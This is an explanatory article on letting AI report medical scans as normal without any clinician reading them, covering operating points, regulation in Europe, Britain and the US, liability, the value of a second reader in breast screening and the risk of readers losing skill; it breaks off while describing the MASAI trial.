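# AI clearance of normal scans without a clinician, and its effect on human oversight

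## What does it mean for AI to clear a scan that no clinician reads?

Autonomous clearance means letting an AI system report a medical scan as normal with no clinician reading it. The patient gets a normal result, the scan is archived, and no trained person sees it unless something later prompts another look. Most of the discussion concerns chest X-rays and screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms. Oxipit already holds European approval for this use on chest X-rays, and the Berlin company Vara holds it for mammograms. Interest in autonomous clearance comes mostly from a shortage of radiologists. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the United Kingdom's shortfall at 30%, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report.

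### From the X-ray machine to the report

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women for breast screening every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. A radiographer takes the images, and a reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The reader may be a radiologist (a doctor specialising in imaging) or belong to one of the other staff groups covered by *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* (2024), such as breast clinicians and radiographers with advanced training. An average read takes 59 seconds, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), a report on GEMINI, a study of AI in the breast screening service at Aberdeen.

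In most organised European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026) describes. If they disagree, or if both see something suspicious, the case usually goes to a consensus meeting or arbitration. Women who are recalled may have more X-ray views, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, and everyone else gets a normal result.

Nearly all women screened for breast cancer don't have it, because they are invited on the basis of age, not because anything seems wrong. At Aberdeen, readers recalled 4.5% of women, and 9.7 in every 1,000 women screened had cancer. The national cancer rate is similar. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026) reports 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women screened in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. At 59 seconds per read, reading every woman's scan twice would take about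 70,000 hours a year, nearly all of it spent on breasts without cancer.

A chest X-ray usually starts with a doctor's question about a particular patient, who may have a cough, have fallen, or have a feeding tube that might be in the wrong place. A radiographer takes the image, and a radiologist or reporting radiographer writes the report, normally without a second reader. By then, the doctor who requested the X-ray has often already looked at the image and acted on it.

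The share of chest X-rays that are normal depends heavily on who is being scanned. Among X-rays taken as a preventive check, between 1% and 20% show disease, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026). *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) had 458 normal images and 64 abnormal ones. In four Danish hospitals, where half the patients were 72 or older, only 37% of chest X-rays were unremarkable. Calling an X-ray unremarkable is also a judgement. Nash and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed definition of normal, and that a normal chest looks different in a healthy young adult than in an old person with chronic lung disease.

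### What AI can do along the way

The oldest role for AI is marking, in which software draws attention to a region of a mammogram and leaves the judgement to the radiologist. Companies have sold such software since the early 2000s, and the early tools flagged too many harmless things, according to Vara's own account of the field. Newer tools also score how suspicious a finding looks. In chest imaging, AI can reorder the worklist so that urgent cases come first. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* describes this use alongside the more ambitious one of ruling out abnormality altogether. Marking, scoring and reordering do not change the number of human reads.

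In breast screening, AI can also replace one of the two readers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies covering about a million screens. In the most common arrangement, the AI and one radiologist each assess the scan, and a human settles any disagreement. Other designs use the AI's score to decide how many people read each scan. In the Swedish trial MASAI, one radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9 and two read scans with a score of 10, so every mammogram still had at least one human reader.

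Autonomous clearance removes that last reader. When a scan scores below a set threshold, the AI's "normal" result is final, and clinicians read only the remaining scans. In the studies of this design that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, the AI removed between 20% and 70% of scans from the readers' workload, though the researchers were mostly using old scans. France's Institut national du cancer has summarised the results of a 2026 trial that tested such a workflow in actual breast screening. Some designs also recall the highest-scoring women without a reader checking their scans first.

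Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, recommend on behalf of the European Society of Breast Imaging that radiologists treat AI as an optional aid and feel free to overrule it. Radiologists cannot overrule AI when it clears a scan that no clinician reads.

### How a score becomes a clearance

The AI outputs a number, and someone has to choose the operating point, the score below which the system calls a scan normal. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) examined the effects of this choice in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, using 1,961 chest X-rays from the four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists labelled 1,231 of the X-rays "remarkable" and 730 "unremarkable". The commercial AI tool estimated the probability of 85 findings. Its vendor rescaled these probabilities and took the highest as an overall score between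 0 and 1.

When set to catch 99.9% of the remarkable X-rays, the AI could clear 24.5% of the unremarkable ones. Lowering the target to 99.0% nearly doubled that share to 47.1%, but lowering it again to 98.0% raised it only to 52.7%. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a 67-year-old woman whose tumour resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The AI flagged her scan at the two stricter settings but would have cleared it at 98.0%.

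People choose cut-offs in different ways. Among the studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, one set its cut-off in advance to remove about half of all examinations from the workload. Another used its validation scans to find a cut-off that kept every cancer the radiologists had caught. Many used the vendor's default. The same cut-off can also flag a different share of scans over time. At Aberdeen, the AI called 14.6% of scans suspicious, compared with 13.0% at the same setting in an earlier study there. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a software change in the mammography machines may have caused the difference. The vendor had recommended recalibrating first, but time and governance rules did not allow it.

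What the score measures also matters. The chest tool in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks for eight findings, rates each from 1 to 100 and counts anything above 50 as positive, a threshold the manufacturer set. "No findings" means that none of the eight scored above 50, which is a narrower claim than "this chest is normal". The researchers could not see scores of 50 or below, so they could not tell a 49 from a 3.

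### Ten thousand mammograms

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening, in an invented example close to the English figures. The readers recall 450 of them, and 90 of those have cancer. Over the next three years, another 30 women who had a normal result are diagnosed with breast cancer. These are interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The English guidance *Breast screening* (2024) gives this rate of 3 per 1,000 and reports that about 80% of interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram. In this example, about 6 of the 30 were visible, most of them very subtle.

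So 96 of the 10,000 mammograms show a cancer, a prevalence of just under 1%. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal scans that readers call abnormal: 90 of 96, or 94%. Specificity is the share of normal scans that they call normal. They recalled 360 women without cancer and correctly passed the other 9,544 out of 9,904, which is 96%. (A programme that counts all 30 interval cancers as misses would credit the same readers with a sensitivity of only 75%, so it is worth checking which sum an author has done.)

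In this arrangement, an AI system reads the scans first and clears some of them, which no clinician then reads. Its negative predictive value is the share of cleared scans that really are normal. The miss rate among cleared scans is the remaining share, those with an abnormality that mattered.

| Rule for clearing | Scans cleared | Cancers among them | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
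| AI, cautious operating point | 5,000 | 2 | 98% | 99.96% |
| AI, looser operating point | 7,000 | 8 | 92% | 99.89% |
| Coin toss | 5,000 | 48 | 50% | 99.04% |
| Clear everything | 10,000 | 96 | 0% | 99.04% |

When fewer than one scan in a hundred is abnormal, even clearing scans by coin toss would give a negative predictive value above 99%, because more than 99% of the scans are normal to begin with. A value that high therefore means little unless the prevalence is known. This happens with real products. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, 2.55% of emergency patients had lung nodules. The AI had a sensitivity of 33.3% for nodules and a negative predictive value of 98.9%, but answering "no nodule" every time would have given a negative predictive value of over 97%.

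The same arithmetic is much less kind where disease is common. At 98.0% sensitivity the AI in the Danish hospitals would have cleared 385 unremarkable X-rays along with about 25 remarkable ones, so about 6% of the cleared pile would have been abnormal, against 0.04% in the cautious row of the table. (Some "remarkable" findings were ones that no doctor would act on.)

### The readers who remain

A clinician can catch an AI error only if they are available to look, skilled enough to see the problem, and viewing the right scan. Oversight capacity is the combination of the number of readers, their skill, and which scans they see.

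Clearance immediately and deliberately changes which scans clinicians see. Their skill can't help the 2 women with cancer in the cautious row, because nobody opens those scans. Those errors are discovered through symptoms, a later screen or an audit. Skill still matters for the other 5,000 scans, where the AI may have given a cancer a low score or marked the wrong spot. The number of clinicians may also change. With two readers per scan, clearance cuts 20,000 reads to 10,000, and a service can use the time saved for harder work or employ fewer readers.

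The worry at the centre of this subject is about skill, and it runs as follows.

1. Readers keep up their skill on hard scans partly by reading large numbers of routine ones, most of them normal.
2. Autonomous clearance takes routine scans away from them.
3. So their skill on hard scans falls, or in the case of trainees never fully forms.
4. AI makes errors on hard scans, and catching those errors takes the same skill.
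5. So more AI errors on hard scans go uncaught.

Nash and colleagues raise many of these concerns about chest X-rays, but offer no measurements. They write that regular exposure to normal images helps radiologists stay confident in calling a study normal, and that reading mostly abnormal ones may shift their threshold. They add that recognising a normal image is a critical skill for trainees, and that some regard it as harder than spotting disease.

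The general argument is much older than medical AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the hard parts harder. She observed that designers leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when things go wrong. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An operator who has spent years watching a machine may therefore be a beginner again when an emergency calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

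The opposing argument is that if clinicians don't have to confirm that normal scans are normal, they have more time and attention for difficult ones. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification* suggests that reading mostly normal scans may itself raise the risk of missing abnormalities. In MASAI, AI cut the reading workload by 44%, and one expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* said this frees time for complex cases when experienced breast radiologists are scarce.

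On this view, readers need not lose practice either. In the invented example, a reader meets a visible cancer about once in 104 scans before clearance and once in 53 afterwards, so someone who reads for the same number of hours would see more of the cases that are supposed to build expertise. Bainbridge's paper also lends this view some support, since it grants that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process in their normal work. A radiologist with a worklist full of flagged scans seems more like that operator than like one who monitors a process that rarely raises an alarm.

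The method behind most projections of what AI will save leaves this dispute out. Researchers replay past human decisions and count the reads AI would have made unnecessary. De Vries and colleagues say their own simulated workflows implicitly assume that changes in workload do not affect how well readers perform.

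## Where may AI clear scans alone, and on what conditions?

In the European Union, companies may sell AI that clears normal scans without a clinician. UK radiation law rules out such clearance, and the US regulator does not appear to have authorised it for any kind of X-ray or scan. Use is rarer than the European approvals suggest, because a hospital can own an approved product and still need a doctor's signature on every report.

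### What a European approval permits

To sell a medical device in the EU, a company must show that the device meets the Medical Device Regulation. For riskier devices, an outside assessor called a notified body checks the evidence before the product can carry a CE mark. In 2022 Oxipit's ChestLink became the first autonomous product in medical imaging to get a CE mark. The mark covers reports on chest X-rays with no abnormality. ChestLink is in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk.

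According to Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*, the approval covered 32 European countries, and fully autonomous use of ChestLink was due to begin in early 2023. Pilot hospitals had already run the software under supervision on more than 500,000 X-rays. Oxipit set it up to report only about 30% of cases on average and leave the rest to radiologists.

A CE mark allows a company to sell a device, but it doesn't determine who has to report an X-ray in a particular country or whether anyone will pay for a report that no doctor signed. Both issues have influenced what hospitals do with ChestLink.

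The fullest account of AI clearing normal scans alone in daily use is a vendor's case study, Oxipit's *Embracing AI for efficient chest X-ray reporting and quality assurance*. Šeškinės Poliklinika, a large public clinic in Lithuania, uses ChestLink for occupational health checks, the X-rays that people need for a job or a licence. The AI reports about 80% of these, and the examining doctor can act on a normal result without waiting for a radiologist. But payment rules require radiologists to sign off on all reports, and Oxipit does not explain how the clinic meets this requirement. Perhaps radiologists sign after the doctor has acted, and the signature is close to a formality. If so, a radiologist may be responsible for X-rays that no radiologist examined.

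Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has been more cautious. It tested ChestLink on about 20,000 chest X-rays and found that the software could report 15–20% of them on its own, but it has not moved to fully autonomous reporting. Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows* gives a legal reason: Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act require a physician to validate a diagnostic result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. Early pilots are testing whether radiographers or physician assistants could check the AI-cleared X-rays first. That would save radiologists' time, but clearance would no longer be autonomous if those staff read every image.

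Other customers are at different stages of adopting autonomous use. Vestre Viken, a Norwegian hospital trust, began a pilot to evaluate ChestLink in June 2025. The diagnostics company Unilabs has an agreement with an option to use it throughout its European group. AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI* reports that a hospital in Limassol, Cyprus, chose Oxipit's software for "semiautonomous" reports. At the Kaunas city polyclinic in Lithuania, ChestLink "can automate" 26% of chest X-ray reports, according to Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation*, but this figure describes potential use. None of these announcements gives the number of X-rays that no clinician reads.

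ChestLink may now reach more hospitals because Sectra, a Swedish imaging software company, has bought its maker, Oxipit. Sectra agreed to the purchase in March 2026 and completed it on 15 April, according to BriefGlance's *Sectra Acquires Oxipit to Boost Autonomous AI in Radiology*. Sectra already offered ChestLink through its marketplace for AI tools. At the Lithuanian clinic, radiologists' resistance faded once the AI worked inside their image-viewing system, so ownership by a company that makes such systems could ease adoption elsewhere. Sectra (2026) plans to keep selling in Europe and to seek approval in other markets.

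### Mammograms and the duty of human oversight

Vara's approval followed in September 2026, also in Class IIb. It covers organised population screening but excludes women with symptoms and diagnostic work after a recall. The AI may report the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that in PRAIM, the large German study Vara cites in support, AI supported radiologists who were double reading and did not clear scans by itself.

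Vara writes that screening programmes won't adopt autonomous clearance "tomorrow, and they are not meant to". In its view, the certificate gives guideline writers a basis to work from and makes more prospective research possible. Some national guidelines bar the practice. More than half of Germany's organised screening programme already runs on Vara's software, so a rule change there could quickly make autonomous clearance available for many women's scans. Neither Vara nor the press coverage of its certificate names a programme that uses autonomous clearance.

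Vara attributes the approval largely to a monitoring system that can trigger a return to full reading, and presents this system as the human oversight required by the EU AI Act. The Act automatically treats AI in medical devices like Vara's as high-risk, and Article 14 obliges providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong output when one's own judgement would have been right.

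Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a doctor to look at every scan. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The legislators could have required a human check on every case in medical imaging too, but they didn't. However, people overseeing autonomous clearance can reverse only the results they check in a sample, so it is an open question whether supervising the system as a whole counts as effective oversight.

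Regulators don't have to answer that question yet. A 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, and Article 14 now applies to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. Vara's blog post and the Leiden case study both treat the duty as already in force. The Next Web calls Vara "early rather than compliant". Because of the postponement, Dutch medical law is the more convincing obstacle at Leiden.

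### The British signature

In the United Kingdom, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, govern the medical use of X-rays, including breast screening. They require every imaging study to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator. Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that a human operator must also be the last to sign the report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal.

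The requirement has a clinical purpose, because a report under IR(ME)R is a recorded clinical evaluation, which includes what the findings imply for the patient. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. An AI given only the image could correctly report the X-ray as normal but fail to recommend the CT scan.

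Other British bodies take a similar view of the law. In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* called autonomous AI "not currently permissible or well-evidenced", but said it could play a greater role in time. The college wants stronger evidence to be required for more autonomous tasks. The Society of Radiographers' *10 key findings from report on regulation of AI in healthcare* also treats human oversight as a requirement of IR(ME)R.

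There is no sign that the position has changed since April. The Royal College of Radiologists' new guidance, *IR(ME)R* (2026), reflects the 2024 amendments to the regulations. Its main updates cover matters such as clinical audit, training and software, but not autonomous reporting.

A larger change may come from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, set up in 2025. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73% of respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. In its recommendations, published on 10 September 2026, the commission proposed staged authorisation, in which a new AI model starts under close supervision and gains fuller permission through its record in use. It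 compared this to a learner driver's L-plates. It also proposed that oversight of autonomous systems should "mirror" how health professionals are assessed, according to HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*.

Staged authorisation would suit autonomous clearance fairly well, since a hospital could have radiologists read every cleared scan at first and fewer as the system's track record grew. But the commission only advises. The government and the MHRA have yet to respond, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Approving a device would also not by itself remove the signature that IR(ME)R requires.

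Even if IR(ME)R were amended, hospitals might not be able to let AI clear every eligible scan alone. Nash and colleagues note that data protection law gives people the right to opt out of significant decisions made solely by automated processing, so hospitals would still need clinicians to read the scans of patients who opt out. Many patients could do so. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology, but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

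### The United States

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous diagnostic AI that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in primary care. No clinician interprets the result. IDx-DR looks for one disease in people already known to be at risk of it. Reporting a chest X-ray as normal is a much broader claim, because it means ruling out everything that would matter on the image.

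The FDA does not appear to have authorised a radiology product that claims to clear scans without a clinician. ChestLink's new owner was still seeking approvals outside Europe in March 2026. The FDA authorised 86 AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, 59 of them in radiology, according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* by the consultancy Innolitics. Only two created new device categories, one for neurological classification and the other for burn wounds. A product that clears scans alone would probably also need a new category, because no previously authorised device does the same job.

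Two AI products that interpret chest X-rays and draft the written report, Cognita CXR and Aidoc's First Read, have received breakthrough designations from the FDA (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The designation gives a company more contact with the FDA and priority in review, but the company still needs authorisation before it can sell the product. Both products also keep a radiologist involved. Licensed radiologists review and finalise Cognita CXR's findings (AuntMinnie, *Cognita CXR AI secures US FDA breakthrough device designation*). They may be tempted to accept a fluent draft too readily, but they have the X-ray in front of them.

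### What radiologists' organisations want

In 2020, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal examinations. *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* (Ridley) reports that one of their reasons was that researchers had no established criteria for ensuring that such software would work equally well at different hospitals.

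In January 2024, the two American societies, the European Society of Radiology (ESR) and their Canadian and Australasian counterparts issued a joint statement that left more room for autonomy. It suggests ways to assess whether an AI tool is suitable for autonomous use. *Guiding AI in radiology*, ESR's later recommendations on the AI Act, lists human oversight as one of nine areas that need attention, to protect clinical decision-making and prevent automation bias.

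The American College of Radiology (ACR) took a still firmer position in 2026, when its council approved the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*. It recommends that only licensed physicians use imaging AI, and only those trained to do the same work without it. Autonomous clearance does not meet this recommendation because no physician is using the AI. The recommendation also depends on physicians staying able to do the work unaided. The college describes its practice parameters as educational and not as a legal standard of care, so the document does not prohibit anything.

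Individual radiologists are more divided than these statements suggest. At the RSNA's 2025 meeting, the chest radiologist Saurabh Jha compared a chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, which a pathologist does not verify by hand. Warren Gefter, also a chest radiologist, replied that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous interpretation and that there are no adequate methods for detecting a decline in its performance. But Gefter accepted that AI does well at narrow tasks, including identifying normal X-rays and screening for tuberculosis where doctors are scarce, and said it was already being used autonomously in such settings. In an impromptu poll, the audience estimated that wide-ranging autonomous reading was perhaps 20 years away.

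Radiologists' opinions have some practical influence. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that the RSNA's director of government relations told the session that policymakers look to radiologists for signs that specific problems have been solved.

### Who answers for a missed finding?

Suppose an AI clears a factory worker's chest X-ray without any radiologist looking at it, and a year later the worker learns that a tumour was visible in the image. If a radiologist had written the report, the dispute would centre on whether a competent radiologist should have seen the tumour.

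Manufacturers' instructions typically make the professional who uses the AI responsible for any resulting decision. Nash and colleagues struggle to see how that could apply to autonomous AI, and report that some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital that deployed it. The Royal College of Radiologists lists other proposals, including sharing liability between the manufacturer and the government, or making the manufacturer alone liable when the AI acts autonomously. Some of its members think a clinician will always bear some responsibility. The American College of Radiology assigns responsibility to the practice and its physician users. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* reports that speakers at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology also held a human ultimately responsible for what AI misses. Neither position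 specifies which person is responsible when no clinician has read the scan.

Responsibility for a miss ought to depend partly on who chose the operating point. Leiden is studying whether a slightly lower sensitivity would let ChestLink clear many more X-rays. A hospital that made such a change to save work would have trouble blaming a miss entirely on the manufacturer. Vara's monitoring system, by contrast, sets each site's operating point, which seems to shift more of the responsibility to the company. The doctor who acted on the normal result might also face questions, particularly if the patient's symptoms called for further tests whatever the X-ray showed.

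Courts have decided few cases about medical AI that failed. The Royal College of Radiologists wants a national deliberation on liability, including cases where a patient argues that failing to use AI was malpractice. Leiden is working on audit logs and insurance cover for disputed cases. In the meantime, the simplest protection for a hospital is to have a radiologist sign the AI's reports. A signature gives the patient someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't make a tumour more likely to be found if the radiologist signs without opening the scan.

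## What does a second reader add, and what is lost when AI takes that place?

A second reader finds roughly one extra cancer for every 1,300 to 2,700 women screened. Whether a second reader also leads to more unnecessary recalls depends largely on how the programme settles disagreements. AI seems able to take over the work of finding extra cancers. In MASAI, the large Swedish trial, screening with AI and mostly one reader found more cancers than two readers did without AI. But a service can also tell from disagreements between readers when one of them is missing things, and this is equally true when one of the two is an AI.

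### Two readers, several sets of rules

The simplest rule is to recall a woman if either reader is suspicious. The programme then catches every cancer that either reader spots, but it also gets both readers' false alarms. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) describe two ways to limit these false alarms. When the readers disagree, a third reader can arbitrate, or the two can discuss the case until they agree.

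In Norway's screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently and score each breast from 1 (no sign of cancer) to 5 (high suspicion). If either gives a score of 2 or more, the case goes to a consensus meeting. In 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to a meeting, and the programme recalled 3.2% of the women it screened, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

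Programmes also differ on whether the second reader knows what the first one decided. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second reader sees the first reader's assessment, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. British reporting systems let second readers look it up. A reader who sees a colleague's "normal" may be inclined to agree, and *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that readers blinded to the first decision recall more women and find more cancers. European guidance used to recommend blinding, but the latest version recommends it only for research, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*.

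European countries adopted double reading to miss fewer cancers. Dinnes, Moss and colleagues noted in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening* that about half of the countries with mammography screening had introduced it despite a lack of direct evidence from national programmes. England also had to find enough readers. Training radiographers gave its programme the capacity for two readers per image, according to PHE Screening's *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016).

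In the United States, one reader per mammogram is the norm, probably in large part because of who pays. A public programme that invites whole age groups can decide to buy a second reading for everyone, but no single body in American screening can make that choice.

### How many cancers does the second reader find?

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton's *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, a review for policymakers in the *British Journal of Radiology*, concludes that the benefit of double reading depends on whether the second reader knows the first reader's opinion and on how a programme combines the two opinions. The largest English study, *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), used a year of routine records on 805,206 women from 33 centres. The table compares it with *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, from the southern Netherlands,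 and with the cohorts pooled by the European Commission, nearly all of which used film mammography.

| Setting | Extra cancers per 1,000 women | Recall, one reader | Recall, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, with arbitration | 0.8 | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Southern Netherlands, blinded | 0.8 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| European Commission's pooled cohorts | 0.4 | 6.0% | 6.5% |

In England, two readers led to fewer recalls than one because of arbitration. If the centres had recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, the recall rate would have been 6.2%. Arbitration spared almost 17,000 women a recall. In a small older study, *The value of arbitration in a breast screening programme* (2004), arbitrators sent 96% of 761 cases back to routine screening. Arbitrators who overrule readers that often may occasionally send home a woman who has cancer, so arbitration can dismiss some of the cancers that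 the second reader finds.

The English comparison has a weakness because no woman in it had only one reader. Its "single reader" was the first of two and knew that a colleague would also look. Someone reading alone might take more care, or recall more women to be safe.

It is also unclear how much the extra cancers matter. Of the 7,055 English cancers, 627 were detected only by the second reader. These were of lower grade and smaller on average (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm among invasive cancers). More of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, a growth still confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Finding such cancers could mean catching disease early or treating women for something that would never have harmed them. The best sign that some of them matter is that interval cancers were less common with two readers (172 per 100,000) than with one (220 per 100,000) in three cohorts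 that the European Commission pooled. The Commission's panel still split on whether the benefits were "small" (ten votes) or "moderate" (nine), and it found no estimates for deaths from breast cancer.

Another objection to double reading is its cost. In a Spanish model, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, each additional cancer found by double reading cost twice as much as the average cancer found by one reader.

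The Commission's panel also observed that double reading helps most where readers are less experienced. When both readers see at least 5,000 mammograms a year, it mainly adds recalls and false positives. If autonomous clearance eroded readers' experience, a second reader would become more valuable at about the time services were giving one up.

Outside screening, double reading is less common and the evidence is more scattered. Geijer and Geijer (2018) reviewed 46 studies and found that the second reader disagreed with the first in 0.4% to 22% of cases, depending on the setting. Reports changed most often when the second reader was a subspecialist. An earlier review by Pow and colleagues covered 41 studies, more than half of them on mammography, and judged double reporting effective, especially for mammography, according to HealthDay's *Double reporting valid for reducing error in diagnosis*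 (2016). Chest X-rays normally have one reader, so autonomous clearance removes the only trained reader.

### Why two readers at 75% don't reach 94%

The Commission's pooled sensitivity for single reading is 75%, so one reader catches about 75 of every 100 cancers. If two readers each have this sensitivity and their misses are independent, the second catches 75% of the 25 cancers that the first missed, or about 19. Together they should find about 94 of the 100.

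The Commission's pooled sensitivity for double reading is 83%. Out of every 100 cancers, the second reader catches 8 that the first reader missed, which is only about a third of the first reader's misses. If the two readers' misses were independent, the second reader would catch nearly 19.

This can happen even if the readers don't influence each other. If 60 of the 100 cancers are plain enough for every reader to see, and each reader has a 3 in 8 chance of spotting any one of the 40 subtler ones, the first reader finds 60 plus 15, or 75. The 25 cancers left are all subtle, so the second reader finds only 3 in 8 of them, or about 9, which brings the total to 84.

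If each reader misses a share *m* of cancers, both miss a share *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*), where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The misses are independent when *ρ* = 0, and when *ρ* = 1 the readers miss exactly the same cancers, so the second reader adds nothing. If *m* = 0.25 and both readers miss 17% of cancers, *ρ* is about 0.57.

That number is rough. The Commission's estimates have wide margins (67% to 94% for double reading), and they describe results after consensus or arbitration, which can dismiss a cancer that one reader had flagged. Sensitivity calculated from interval cancers also counts tumours that were not visible on the mammogram. No reader could have found those, so both readers miss them, which raises the correlation.

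### Do AI and human readers miss different cancers?

A second reader with different blind spots from the first would be worth more than an equally good one with the same blind spots. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best data on whether AI is such a reader. At six German sites, two radiologists and an AI called Transpara each assessed the mammograms of 15,356 women. The radiologists did not see the AI's results until the consensus meeting, and any of the three could send a case there. The process found 115 cancers.

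The average radiologist flagged 88 of the 115 cancers and missed 27. A second radiologist caught 17 of those 27, and AI caught about 23. Part of AI's advantage is that it flagged more cancers overall, 102 of the 115. But its success rate fell only from 89% overall to 85% on the cancers that a radiologist had missed, while the second radiologist's fell from 77% to 63%. One would expect this if AI's misses overlap less with a radiologist's than another radiologist's do.

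There are good reasons to be cautious about this calculation. It includes only the 115 cancers that someone found, and adding those that both radiologists and AI missed would increase the overlap. The difference between one radiologist with AI (about 111 cancers) and two radiologists (105) was not statistically significant. AI also flagged more scans, so replacing one radiologist with it would have sent 1,848 cases to the consensus meeting instead of 1,403, although recalls would hardly have changed.

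Older data suggest the same. In retrospective studies cited by Lång and colleagues, the AI gave its top score to 45% of interval cancers, on a scale meant to put only about a tenth of scans in that group. Two human readers had typically passed those mammograms. But a high score for the whole examination doesn't prove that the AI had found the right spot.

The cancers that AI adds can differ in type from those it loses. In the German study, all nine invasive cancers that only AI found were luminal A-like, a type that tends to grow slowly, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type. AI caught 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which often look subtle on a mammogram, whereas the average radiologist caught 7. Of the 12 triple-negative cancers, AI caught 8 and the average radiologist caught 10. These numbers are far too small to be conclusive, but a service that replaced a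 radiologist with AI based on total cancers found would not notice this kind of trade-off.

### From ScreenTrustCAD to MASAI

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in 2023, was an early prospective test of AI as one of the two readers. Two radiologists and AI assessed the mammograms of about 55,000 women, and the researchers compared how many cancers different combinations of readers would have found. One radiologist plus AI detected 261 cancers and two radiologists detected 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). ScreenTrustCAD's senior author, Fredrik Strand, said in AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* that it was "safe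 to say" that AI could now assist and replace radiologists' reads.

The study compared strategies without putting AI alone into practice. Under that strategy, nobody would read the scans that AI didn't flag, but in the study two radiologists read them, each working throughout as one of a pair. The AI-alone result is therefore less direct evidence for autonomous clearance than it looks.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the AI system Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and only scans scoring 10 had a second reader. The radiologists could see the score from the start. On scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious spots, which readers switched on only after looking at the images without them. They had instructions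 to recall women whose scans scored in the top 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

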